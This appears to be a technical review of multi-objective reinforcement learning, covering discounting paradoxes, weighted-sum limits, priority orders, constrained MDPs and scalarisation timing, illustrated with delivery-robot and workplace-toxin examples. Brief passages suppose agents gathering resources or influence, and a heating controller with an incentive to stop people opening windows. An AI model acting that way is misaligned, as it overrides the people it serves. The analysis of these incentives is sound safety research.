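Reversals can occur even when every quantity has its own constant discount factor. Pitis gives the example of someone who either works or plays each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day, with a discount factor of 0.5 because the person cares much less about future play than about play today. Work is worth 0.3 a day, with a discount factor of 0.9 because its benefits come later anyway, so another day's delay matters little. The value of a plan is its discounted play plus its discounted work.

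| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day, the four plans have the same scores, so the person plays and postpones work again. Someone who makes a new plan every morning will play forever and end up with 1.00, the worst result in the table.

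The preference changes because the relative value of play and work changes over time. Viewed from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27, so working is slightly better. A day later, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3, so playing is much better.

An ordinary policy, which depends only on the current situation, cannot carry out the best plan either. The situation is the same every morning, so the policy has to use the same action probabilities every day. The best such policy is to work every day, which scores 3.00.

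### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves the general problem. The theorem concerns an agent that combines the preferences of several people, or several objectives of one person, and it has these premises:

- **Expected utility.** Each individual's preferences, and the combined preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks tomorrow's options today in the same order as it will rank them tomorrow. The individuals' own preferences must meet this condition too.
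- **Pareto indifference.** If every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The method has to work for any individual preferences that meet the first two conditions, including conflicting ones with different discount factors.

A technical condition also requires that every individual's preferences can make a difference, so no weight is zero. Finally, preferences about the future must depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no combined preferences can meet all these conditions.

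The proof computes one number in two ways. Expected utility and dynamic consistency together imply that the value of taking an action and then following a plan is the immediate reward plus a discount factor times the plan's value from the next state. Harsanyi's theorem makes the combined value a weighted sum of the individual values. Suppose two plans start tomorrow, after the same action today. D₁ is how much better the first plan is than the second for individual 1, from tomorrow's point of view, and D₂ is the same difference for individual 2. Today's rewards are the same under both plans, so they cancel when one plan's value is subtracted from the other's.

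To get the combined difference as it looks today, the agent can discount each individual's difference and then combine them:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

Or it can combine the differences first and then apply its own discount factor γ:

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two results must be equal for every pair of plans. If D₁ is zero and D₂ is not, this requires γ₂ = γ. If D₂ is zero and D₁ is not, it requires γ₁ = γ. So both individuals must have the same discount factor as the agent, which contradicts the premise that their discount factors can differ.

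Suitable pairs exist because the individuals can disagree. Suppose Alice ranks plans A, B and C in that order and Bob ranks them in reverse. At some odds, Alice is indifferent between B and a lottery over A and C. Unless Bob's preferences are an exact mirror image of hers, he isn't indifferent at the same odds, so D₁ is zero and D₂ is not. At other odds, Bob is indifferent and Alice has a preference.

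In the work and play example, playing for one more day instead of starting work tomorrow gives 0.5 more play and 0.3 less work. Tomorrow, the combined difference will be +0.2, which favors playing. Viewed from today, play is discounted by a factor of 0.5 and work by 0.9, so the difference is 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02, which favors starting work. This is the gap between 3.18 and 3.20 in the table. A single positive discount factor could not produce this reversal, because multiplying 0.2 by a positive number cannot give a negative one.

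If all the quantities have the same discount factor, the contradiction disappears and an ordinary weighted sum works. A company that combines its own parcels, energy use and near-misses can choose one factor for all of them. The choice is harder when the quantities are the preferences of different people, because using a common factor means overriding someone's view of how much the future matters. Pitis asks whether there might be an objectively correct time preference to impose on everyone, but leaves the question open.

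### Weights that change over time

Pitis's own solution is to make the agent's weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each quantity's weight by that quantity's discount factor. In the example, play and work both start with a weight of 1. On the second day their weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so a day of play is worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27, the same values they had when viewed from the first day. The person therefore works on the second day. Work stays ahead on every later day, so the person keeps to the original plan.

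The premises determine only the ratio between the weights. Their overall scale depends on the agent's discount factor, which Pitis describes as an unanswered normative question. The agent has to remember one extra number for each quantity. If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent can keep a single step count instead.

For years, researchers in operations research had been using policies that depend on time. Feinberg and Shwartz wanted to add up costs that shrink at unrelated rates, such as production costs that fall as workers gain experience and computing costs that fall as processors improve. They made this a standard problem by including time in the state. The earlier *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) shows that a policy that ignores time can fall short of the best achievable score by more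 than some fixed amount, even if it randomizes its actions. But if the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is always an optimal policy that stops depending on time after some point, as in the simple case of playing once and then working forever.

*Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2010) extends this result to a wider class of discount curves. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* also extends it to problems that combine a main objective with limits on some discounted totals. In these problems, an optimal policy may have to randomise early on, but this adds no more actions than there are constraints.

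The result can fail if one quantity is a long-run average instead of a discounted sum. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* finds that an optimal policy may then not exist. Suppose the person in Pitis's example scores each plan by adding discounted play to the average work per day over an endless future. Playing one more day before starting work always raises the score, because it adds play and no finite delay changes the average. But playing forever reduces the average to zero, so there is no best day to start.

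### Two owners with different patience

People with different discount factors can disagree about what to do even if they receive the same rewards. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each loses $1 million in the year of the work and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice would expand at once because her discount factor is 2/3, while Bob would never expand because his is 1/3.

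Their discounted earnings add up to $13 million if they expand immediately, $14 million if they wait one year, $14.11 million if they wait two, $14 million if they wait three, and $13.5 million if they never expand. Waiting two years is best. But if an agent recalculates every year on the same basis, it will always find that waiting two more years is best, so the hotel will never expand.

The combined discount weights for successive years are 2, 1, 5/9 and 1/3. The ratio of each weight to the one before is 0.5, then 0.56, then 0.6, and it rises towards 2/3. The sum of the two exponential curves is thus steep at first and flatter later, much like the hyperbolic curve.

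Bahmani and colleagues prove that when quantities are discounted at different rates, a policy with a step counter can always achieve the best possible total. They also prove that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close. Deciding whether a policy without a counter can reach a given total is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. For agents with several owners, this seems a good reason not to insist on simple, time-independent policies.

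The method first finds the long-run policy that is best for the most patient owner, and uses the next most patient owner's preferences only to break ties. Less patient owners can influence only the early steps.

### The cost of keeping the original plan

Suppose a household robot starts with equal weights for Alice, whose discount factor is 0.99 per day, and Bob, whose factor is 0.95. If the robot multiplies each weight by that person's discount factor every day, after 100 days Bob's weight is about a sixtieth of Alice's. Bob's discount factor measures how much he cared on day one about later days, and he never agreed to count for less when those days arrived. On day 100, he cares about that day as much as he once cared about day one, but the robot is still following the preferences he had at the start.

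Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship, following earlier work in economics. It is close to the definition of dynamic consistency, which prevents later preferences from overturning earlier ones. Strotz described the same difficulty within one person's life, writing that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". A first-period dictatorship is an odd property for a long-lived agent. Meinert and colleagues, for example, want continually learning agents to revise how they trade off delays, competing objectives and risks as conditions and priorities change.

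Giving every later moment a positive weight in the decision doesn't fully solve the problem. If utilities have limits, the weights of an endless series of moments have to shrink, so some finite group at the beginning still determines the choice. Treating all moments alike has a different drawback. In the work and play example, the best policy that ignores time is to work every day, which scores 3.00, although playing once first would raise the first day's score to 3.20 and, in Pitis's view, hurt nobody.

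### Historical discounting

A simple compromise is to reset the weights every N steps. Each reset brings another day of play, but the first day's planner loses little because that planner hardly cares about the distant future. Someone who plays once and then works for 30 days already does better than someone who works every day, whatever happens afterwards.

Pitis prefers to fade out old preferences gradually, with a method called historical discounting. At each step, the old weight is multiplied by its discount factor as usual. The new weight is η times this discounted weight plus (1 − η) times the weight the agent would choose based only on its current preferences. If η = 1, the preferences at the first step determine all later weights, and if η = 0, each step's weight depends only on the preferences at that step.

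Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which the person's tastes change. Over the first ten days, the person gradually loses interest in constant play and comes to value an occasional day off, worth 0.5 if there has been no play in the previous nine days. The last column of the table shows each resulting plan's score under the first day's preferences.

| η | Resulting plan | First day's score |
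|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 days, then play every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the first day's planner gets 97% of the best possible score, and the person's new tastes take over after about two weeks. This is an attractive tradeoff, but it comes from one small example with two activities. A designer would also have to choose η, which determines how long old preferences last, without guidance from the theorem.

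### The discount factor as a safety setting

Some people worry that a capable agent would gather money, equipment or influence because these are useful for almost any goal. A low discount factor γ weakens this motive. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point now to gain 5 points after 20 steps. This is worthwhile only if 5γ²⁰ is greater than 1, so γ must exceed about 0.923. At γ = 0.9 the future gain is worth only 0.61 now, and at 0.95 it is worth 1.79. If the gain comes after 100 steps instead, the threshold rises to about 0.984.

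The protection is weaker against large or quick gains. Giving up 1 point to gain 1,000 points 20 steps later increases the discounted total at any γ above about 0.71. Protection also depends on the shape of the discount curve. The weights in hyperbolic discounting have no finite sum, so the agent has no effective horizon, and with k = 1 it would still give up 1 point for 1,000 points 500 steps later. These calculations assume that the agent maximises the discounted total, which training with a low γ does not guarantee.

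Impatience also makes an agent neglect delayed harm. Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns one extra parcel now but loosens a paving slab, which causes a near-miss 50 hours later. With γ = 0.9, the penalty of 20 points is worth about 0.1 now, so the robot takes the shortcut. A penalty of 195 would be just enough to prevent this, but no fixed penalty works for every delay. If the near-miss came after 100 hours, the penalty would have to exceed 37,000.

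Discounting the robot's gains more steeply than harm, with a discount factor of 0.9 for parcels and energy and 0.99 for near-misses, brings back the procrastination problem in a more worrying form. Suppose the robot's brakes are worn, which adds an expected 0.1 points of harm every hour until it stops for a repair. Stopping for the repair means losing 6 points in deliveries.

If the robot never gets the repair, the discounted harm adds up to 10 points, so an immediate repair is better. But the lost deliveries count for less the later they happen, so the best plan is to get the repair after 19 hours, for a total loss of about 2.5 points. If the robot recalculates an hour later, it will again choose to wait 19 hours. A robot that keeps recalculating will therefore drive with worn brakes forever, while always planning to fix them.

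Updating the weights as Pitis suggests would make the robot keep its appointment, but the weight on near-misses would grow by 10% an hour relative to the weight on parcels. Even with good brakes, the careful plan initially scores 7 points an hour for parcels and energy and loses 1 for near-misses. After 21 hours, the near-miss penalty exceeds the 7 points, and the robot stays in the depot for good. Historical discounting avoids this. With η = 0.9, a near-miss eventually counts as much as about 36 parcels instead of 20, and the robot keeps working.

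A single discount factor of 0.99 for everything would be simpler. The robot would repair its brakes immediately, because each hour of delay would save 0.06 points and lose 0.1. But it would also find the investment that returns 5 points after 20 steps very attractive, because that return would have a present value of about 4.1. Raising a common discount factor to give distant harm more weight also gives distant gains more weight.

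In *On multiple discount rates*, Chambers and Echenique study ways to choose when the right discount rate is uncertain. One rule prefers one option to another only if the first is better at every discount factor in a set, another uses an average factor, and a pessimistic rule scores each option at the factor that gives it the lowest score. Suppose the company applies the pessimistic rule, with factors of 0.9 and 0.99, to the change each option makes compared with carrying on as before. The robot rejects the 20-step investment, which scores badly at 0.9, and the shortcut, which scores very badly at 0.99. But it also rejects the brake repair, because at 0.9 the repair loses 6 points and prevents only 1 point of harm. Preventing future harm is a form of investment, so a rule that discourages investment will sometimes discourage safety work too.

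## Combining rules other than a weighted sum

An objective can go wrong because someone chose poor weights or a poor discount factor, or because no weights would have worked. Suppose a robot carries meals to two villages, East and West, and its owner counts the meals each village receives. Each day, the robot can deliver 10 meals to East, 10 to West, or 4 to each, because visiting both takes more travel time. An owner who wants both villages to eat would choose 4 to each, but no weighted sum selects that option.

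### What a weighted sum cannot select

If East's meals have weight w and West's have weight 1 − w, serving only East scores 10w, serving only West scores 10(1 − w), and the shared route scores 4 whatever w is. One of the two weights is always at least a half, so one of the single-village routes scores at least 5. If the owner instead scores each route by the smaller of its two meal counts, the single-village routes score 0 and the shared route wins with 4.

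Roijers and colleagues give a similar example about mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies more clients, even if no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every quantity and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. All three meal routes are on it, since switching from any one to another gives one village fewer meals. A graph with East's meals on one axis and West's on the other shows why a weighted sum can select only part of the front. For given weights, points with equal scores form a straight line, and higher scores lie on parallel lines further out. The best option is the one on the outermost line.

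The straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10) passes through (5, 5). The shared route, at (4, 4), lies behind that line, in a concave part of the front, so one of the end points has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights. If the shared route delivered 6 meals to each village, it would lie beyond the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Mixing policies can sometimes replace the missing compromise. A robot that tosses a fair coin each morning to choose a village delivers an average of 5 meals a day to each, more than the compromise's 4. Alternating between policies can also work, as in an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from a 1982 paper. An agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating between the first two is worth about (15.8, 14.2) in total, while always taking (1, 1) is worth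 (10, 10). Roijers and colleagues conclude that if random choices are acceptable and only averages matter, mixtures of the policies that are optimal under some weights are enough, and the rest of the Pareto front is unnecessary.

Random choices are not always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where tossing a coin may be unethical. Averages are also not always what matters most, since a village that receives 10 meals one day and none the next goes hungry half the time.

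### The minimum and softer versions of it

The minimum rule scores an option by its lowest quantity:

U = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Taking the minimum suits cases where a surplus of one thing cannot make up for a lack of another, such as the hospital robot's drug and syringe, or where the quantities belong to different people and the worst-off person matters most. The quantities need a common scale, because 12 parcels and 4 kilowatt-hours cannot be compared directly.

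Under this rule, only improving the lowest quantity can raise the score. It ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, so an agent might choose (4, 4), the dominated option. A designer can fix this by breaking ties on the second-lowest quantity. The problem is harder when the agent cannot raise the lowest quantity. If a broken bridge limits West to one meal a day, the robot scores 1 whether it brings East one meal or nine. Even with the tie-break, the robot would give up any number of East's meals for a tiny improvement in West's.

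A softer version of the minimum rule replaces each quantity q with −e^(−kq) and adds the results, where the designer chooses a positive k. Low values then lower the total much more than high values raise it. With k = 1, a single-village route scores about −1 and the shared route about −0.04, so the shared route ranks higher. As k grows, the ranking approaches that of the minimum. As k shrinks, the curve becomes almost straight over the relevant range, and below about 0.08 a single-village route ranks higher again.

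This curve flattens quickly. With k = 1, raising a village's supply from 10 meals to 1,000 adds less than 0.0001 to the score, so the agent has almost no reason to pursue large gains. A designer who wants the agent to pursue them could use ln(1 + q) for gains and 1 − e^(−q) for losses, where q is now the change from some neutral level. Even so, the trade-offs soon become extreme. Offsetting a loss of 1 in one quantity requires a gain of about 4.6 in another, offsetting a loss of 2 requires a gain of 594, and offsetting a loss of 3 requires a gain of about 194 million. The designer therefore has to choose the units and the neutral level carefully. Switching to units half the size, for example, would turn a loss of 1 and a gain of 4.6 into a loss of 2 and a gain of 9.2, far short of the 594 needed to offset that loss.

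Because these soft rules still add one function per quantity, they cannot distinguish between the hospital robot's two plans for delivering the drug and the syringe. The true minimum can, because it averages 0.5 for the plan that delivers both items half the time and 0 for the plan that always delivers exactly one.

### Distance to a target point

Another rule starts from an ideal result p, usually the best level of each quantity on its own, and scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall. It is named after the mathematician Chebyshev:

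U = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − qᵢ| − ε Σᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

The small number ε ensures that an improvement in any quantity raises the score, which the plain minimum does not. In the meals example, with p = (10, 10), equal weights of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the single-village routes score −5.05 and the shared route wins with −3.06.

Unlike a weighted sum, minimizing the largest weighted shortfall can select any option on the Pareto front. The designer can set each weight to 1 divided by the desired option's shortfall on that quantity, so that all its weighted shortfalls equal 1. An option whose largest weighted shortfall was below 1 would be better on every quantity, which is impossible if the desired option is on the front.

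The choice of p matters as much as the weights. If the owner raises East's target from 10 meals to 20 and keeps the equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for serving only East, 8 for the shared route and 10 for serving only West. The robot then serves only East, although the available routes have not changed. The weights may also be hard to interpret. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) make this complaint about such rules in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* and recommend ranking the quantities instead.

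### Priority orders

In a strict priority order, the agent compares options on the most important quantity and looks at the next one only if the options tie, so nobody has to decide how much of one quantity is worth a given amount of another. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a driving system might put avoiding collisions first, traffic rules second, and fuel and comfort last.

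Under a strict priority order, lower-ranked quantities matter only when the higher-ranked ones tie exactly, which is rare. If the delivery robot ranks near-misses first, it prefers the careful plan, with 0.05 near-misses an hour, to the fast plan, with 0.3, but it prefers staying in the depot to either. The order also makes even the smallest reduction in the chance of a near-miss worth giving up any number of parcels, which violates one of the axioms behind expected utility.

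A priority order becomes usable when the designer sets a threshold for every quantity except the last, and the agent treats anything at or beyond that threshold as equally good. If up to 0.1 near-misses an hour is acceptable, the careful plan and the depot option tie on safety, and the careful plan wins because it delivers more parcels. The fast plan still loses. Some proposals for agents that accept human correction also rely on priority orders.

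A threshold makes the value of safety jump. If the limit is 0.1 near-misses, a plan with 0.101 near-misses and a thousand parcels ranks below one with 0.1 near-misses and a single parcel. Within the limit, extra safety has no value, so a plan with 0.1 near-misses and 12 parcels ranks above one with no near-misses and 11.9 parcels.

The designer can instead allow some slack from the best achievable level. Tercan and Prabhu compare a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with slack that allows a journey at most 20% slower than the fastest possible. Slack should be measured from the best option, not between pairs of options. Suppose an agent treats any two plans within 0.1 near-misses of each other as equally safe, and then prefers the one that delivers more parcels. Its three plans have 0, 0.08 and 0.16 near-misses and deliver 1, 5 and 9 parcels respectively. It prefers the second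 plan to the first and the third to the second, but it also prefers the first to the third, which is less safe, so it has no best plan.

Learning a policy for such an order is difficult. A common method estimates, for each action in each state, how much of every quantity the agent can expect. It keeps the actions that meet the first threshold and chooses among them using the next quantity. Tercan and Prabhu tested this method on a maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The only reward for the first priority comes at the goal. If the threshold equals that reward, discounting lowers the expected reward below the threshold for every action except the last step, so the agent ignores the bad tiles for most of the journey. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold as long as the agent could still reach the goal afterward. The agent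 can then wander on safe tiles and never arrive.

Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. At each update, it searches for a change that improves the most important unmet objective without worsening the ones above it. In the maze where the older method fails, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, with the priorities reversed, 7 of 10 did. This is progress, but results still vary too much between training runs to rely on the method for safety.

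More recent methods build on this approach. *LPPG-RL* (2025) also looks for updates that respect the higher priorities, and concentrates training on whichever priority currently needs work, without hand-set weights. Yang and colleagues train agents from recorded data, so the agents do not have to cause accidents to learn. Their method first reduces the expected cost of unsafe behaviour, then increases reward while trying to keep that cost within a budget. They report fewer violations and better performance on robotics and driving tasks than other methods that learn safe behaviour from recordings. However, the second stage uses an adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour, so in practice the method is close to the constrained approach below.

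### Constraints with a budget

Instead of ranking the quantities, a designer can choose one to maximise and set limits on the others. For the delivery robot, the objective might be to deliver as many parcels as possible with no more than 0.1 near-misses an hour on average. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Its general form is

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

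where π is the policy, V₀ is the expected amount of the main quantity, the other V's are the expected amounts of the limited quantities, and each cᵢ is a required level. For something harmful, V is the negative of the amount, so 0.1 near-misses becomes −0.1.

Limits are often easier to state than weights, because regulators and managers already think in terms of them. But a limit gives no guidance when the agent cannot meet it. If roadworks mean that even the safest delivery route has 0.15 near-misses an hour and the robot has to deliver something, no policy meets the limit. An agent following a priority order that puts safety first would still choose that route. Tercan and Prabhu suggest combining the two approaches by adding constraints in order of importance until no policy can meet them all.

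The usual way to solve a constrained problem turns the limits back into weights, called Lagrange multipliers:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ)

For fixed multipliers, this is a weighted sum minus a constant. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea of finding the right multipliers, using them as weights and giving the agent an ordinary scalar reward.

The delivery robot's two plans show why a weighted sum can fail to enforce a limit. Leaving energy aside, the fast plan delivers 12 parcels an hour with 0.3 near-misses, and the careful plan delivers 9 with 0.05. The best the robot can do within the limit of 0.1 near-misses an hour is to use the fast plan 20% of the time, which delivers 9.6 parcels an hour. The correct multiplier is 12 parcels per near-miss, but with it both plans and every mixture of them score 8.4, so the robot has no reason to choose the 20%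 mixture over using the fast plan all the time. With any lower multiplier it prefers the fast plan, and with any higher one it prefers the careful plan.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move a third of the time, everything she does has the same expected result. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Her only safe strategy is one that leaves Bob nothing to gain from changing his, and his fixed probabilities give her no reason to choose it. *ReLOAD* notes an exception for extreme limits, where one quantity dominates. For example, if the limit were 0.3 near-misses, the robot could simply use the fast plan.

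Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple task that no fixed weights can specify. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy picks each of the two available moves with equal probability, which splits the agent's time equally between the three places. Suppose time at the base is worth 1 and time in either region is worth λ. If λ is below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If λ is above 1, it enters one region and never leaves. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

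The proposed solution is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent works. After each period, a multiplier goes up if the agent fell short of the corresponding requirement and down if the agent exceeded it, but never below zero. The delivery robot would start with a low penalty and use the fast plan. As near-misses built up, the penalty would rise above 12 and the robot would switch to the careful plan until the penalty fell again. In the long run, it would use the fast plan about 20% of the time.

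Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages satisfy all the limits and the main quantity comes close to its best possible value under some conditions, one of which is that some policy meets every limit by a margin. The proof applies only while the updates continue. If they stop and the robot keeps its latest policy, it could use the fast plan forever.

A limit on an average lets harmless situations offset dangerous ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which an agent starts on the left or the right. It gains a point of the limited quantity when it starts on the right and loses a point when it starts on the left and moves. The average must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, it can move in a third of those cases. If it starts there 60% of the time, it can move in two thirds of them. Each move is just as harmful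 as before, but the agent starts on the right more often and so gains more points to offset the harm. Similarly, a city-wide limit on near-misses would allow all of them to happen outside one school.

Some companies may also refuse to use a randomized policy in their robots, because random decisions are hard to explain to customers or accident investigators. The best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomized one, and checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

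The strictest alternative applies the limit to every step. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) studies such limits and shows that, if some policy can satisfy them, the problem is equivalent to an unconstrained one with bounded rewards. These limits work well for things the agent controls directly, such as its speed near pedestrians, but badly for accidents that depend partly on chance, because the agent may be able to guarantee no near-misses only by staying in the depot.

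### Set points

For some quantities, both too little and too much are bad. A hospital needs enough blood in stock but will waste it if it orders too much. A set point rule penalises the distance from a target level p, for example with

U = −Σᵢ wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)²

Squaring the errors penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. A designer who tolerates small deviations can set a target range instead of a single target value, with no penalty inside the range.

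These rules do not fit the usual definition of the Pareto front, which assumes that more of each quantity is always better. The definition applies if the designer treats closeness to the target, rather than the raw reading, as the measured quantity.

A set point removes the reward for accumulating without limit, which seems useful for safety. A robot with a target of 100 parcels gains nothing from delivering 101. But the target doesn't limit how much effort the robot puts into making sure it has met it. If the robot is 99.9% sure that it has delivered exactly 100, checking again could raise this to 99.99% and improve its expected score. Unless the objective penalizes checking, the robot may never stop checking.

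A squared penalty also penalizes fluctuations, because its expected value is the squared distance between the average and the target, plus the variance. A heating system that holds a room at its target of 20 degrees scores better than one whose room varies around 20, so it has an incentive to stop people from opening the windows. If a designer applied the penalty only to the average temperature, the system could alternate between 10 and 30 degrees and get a perfect score.

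### Each step, each run or the average

As in the heating example, anyone using a nonlinear rule must decide when to apply it. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares three possibilities. In the formulas below, u is the combining rule and rₜ is the list of readings at step t.

- Each step: E[ Σₜ γᵗ u(rₜ) ]. The rule turns every step's readings into one number, and the agent adds up the numbers. Researchers call this RSR, for returns of scalarised rewards.
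- Each run: E[ u(Σₜ γᵗ rₜ) ]. The agent totals each quantity over a run, applies the rule to the totals, and averages the results over possible runs. This is ESR, for expected scalarised returns.
- The average over runs: u( E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ). The agent averages the totals over possible runs before it applies the rule. This is SER, for scalarised expected returns.

With a weighted sum, all three give the same answer. With the minimum, they can disagree even about simple choices. The table compares the shared meal route with a coin toss between the villages on a single day, and with serving East one day and West the next, without discounting.

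| Minimum applied to | Coin toss, one day | Shared route, one day | Alternating, two days | Shared route, two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Each run | 0 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| The average over runs | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 |

If the meals spoil overnight, each village needs food every day, so the robot should apply the minimum to each day's deliveries. If the meals keep, alternating is better than the shared route because each village receives 10 meals over two days instead of 8. The coin toss looks better than the shared route only when the minimum is applied to the average over runs, even though one village or the other gets nothing in each run.

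Mertens and colleagues give a realistic example of each. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average speed and power use. A patient goes through a course of treatment only once, so they care about their own outcome, not the average over many imaginary patients. The harm from a car collision depends on the force of that collision, and many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash.

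This choice is easy to make by accident. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up scalar rewards, so a designer who uses the minimum of the measured quantities at each step as the reward has chosen the step-level version. If the designer wanted balanced totals over a month, training will optimize the wrong objective, even if it works well.

Applying the rule to whole runs also requires the agent to remember the rewards it has already received. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5) to its totals, and its final score is the smaller total. If its earlier rewards add up to (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5). If they add up to (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). The current state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on that state will get one of these choices wrong.

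### Scheduling workers around a toxin

Mertens and colleagues used a simulated workplace to test how much the timing matters. Three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxin, and each day an agent assigns one worker to each task. The tasks have toxicity levels of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by 1 minus the worker's skill, plus random noise, with a minimum of zero. The least skilled worker receives about 56 units on the most toxic task, while the most skilled receives about 17.5.

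The objective gives each worker a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. The score falls along an S-shaped curve from near 1 at low doses to near 0 at high ones. It passes through 0.5 at a limit of 25 units for a daily dose and 400 for the total over a 30-day run. The researchers trained one agent for each of the three timings, and a fourth that used the product of all three scores.

| Rule applied to | Policy the agent learned |
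|---|---|
| Each day | Keep workers on the tasks that match their skill, with little switching |
| Each month | Switch workers so that all three end up near 400, with some days over the daily limit |
| The average over months | Rotate the two most skilled workers below 400 and expose the least skilled to more |
| All three combined | Switch workers, but put the least skilled mainly on the most toxic task |

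Mertens and colleagues take the sacrifice of the least skilled worker as a sign that the problem is too hard and the employer needs more staff or better protection. The task toxicities support this interpretation, because no schedule can keep all three workers' monthly doses at or below 400 on average. A task's toxicity is the worker's dose divided by 1 minus their skill. The three toxicities add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month before noise, regardless of who does what. If each worker received a monthly dose of exactly 400, the same calculation would give a total of only 3,100.

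However, the timing explains less of the difference between the policies than the comparison suggests. When all three workers are near 400, each scores about 0.5, totalling about 1.5. If the least skilled worker always does the most toxic task and the others do the lighter ones, the total is close to 2, because two workers are well within the limit. An agent that fully optimised the monthly rule would therefore also overexpose one worker. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each timing, and the one for the monthly rule probably did not find the best policy.

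The daily rule is also less safe for employees than Mertens and colleagues suggest. If matching tasks to skill means that the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, that worker receives about 525 units a month.

The agent sacrifices one worker mainly because the workers' scores are added up. An S-shaped curve adds almost no further penalty once a dose is far above the limit, so the agent gets a higher total by concentrating harm on one person. If the company scored each schedule by its worst-off worker, the balanced schedule would get nearly 0.5 and the schedule that sacrifices one worker would get nearly 0.

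Mertens and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, with one invented workplace and three training runs per method. The study shows that the timing of a rule deserves attention, but not how often the timing changes the outcome in practice. They expect real problems to involve several timescales at once. In radiotherapy, for example, each session must spare the surrounding organs, and the total dose must be large enough to kill the tumour.

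### Other ways to summarise a sequence of rewards

The rules so far combine different quantities but still add up each one over time. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discounted sum over time with other summaries, such as the maximum or minimum. For example, a chemist looking for a new drug cares about the best compound found, not the total quality of all compounds tested, and a network engineer cares about the slowest link on a route.

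The method works for summaries that a computer can build up one reward at a time. The discounted sum is the current reward plus γ times the discounted sum of the rest. The discounted maximum is the larger of the current reward and γ times the discounted maximum of the rest, and the discounted minimum works the same way. Other summaries need more than one running number. For the mean, the computer keeps a count and a total and divides at the end. For the range, it keeps the highest and lowest rewards and subtracts. The method also handles the variance and the Sharpe ratio, a finance measure equal to average return divided by its variability.

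This structure lets Tang and colleagues adapt standard learning algorithms without changing the rewards or the description of the state. They tested the adapted algorithms in discrete and continuous environments and on choosing an investment portfolio, and report that the algorithms optimised a wide range of objectives effectively.

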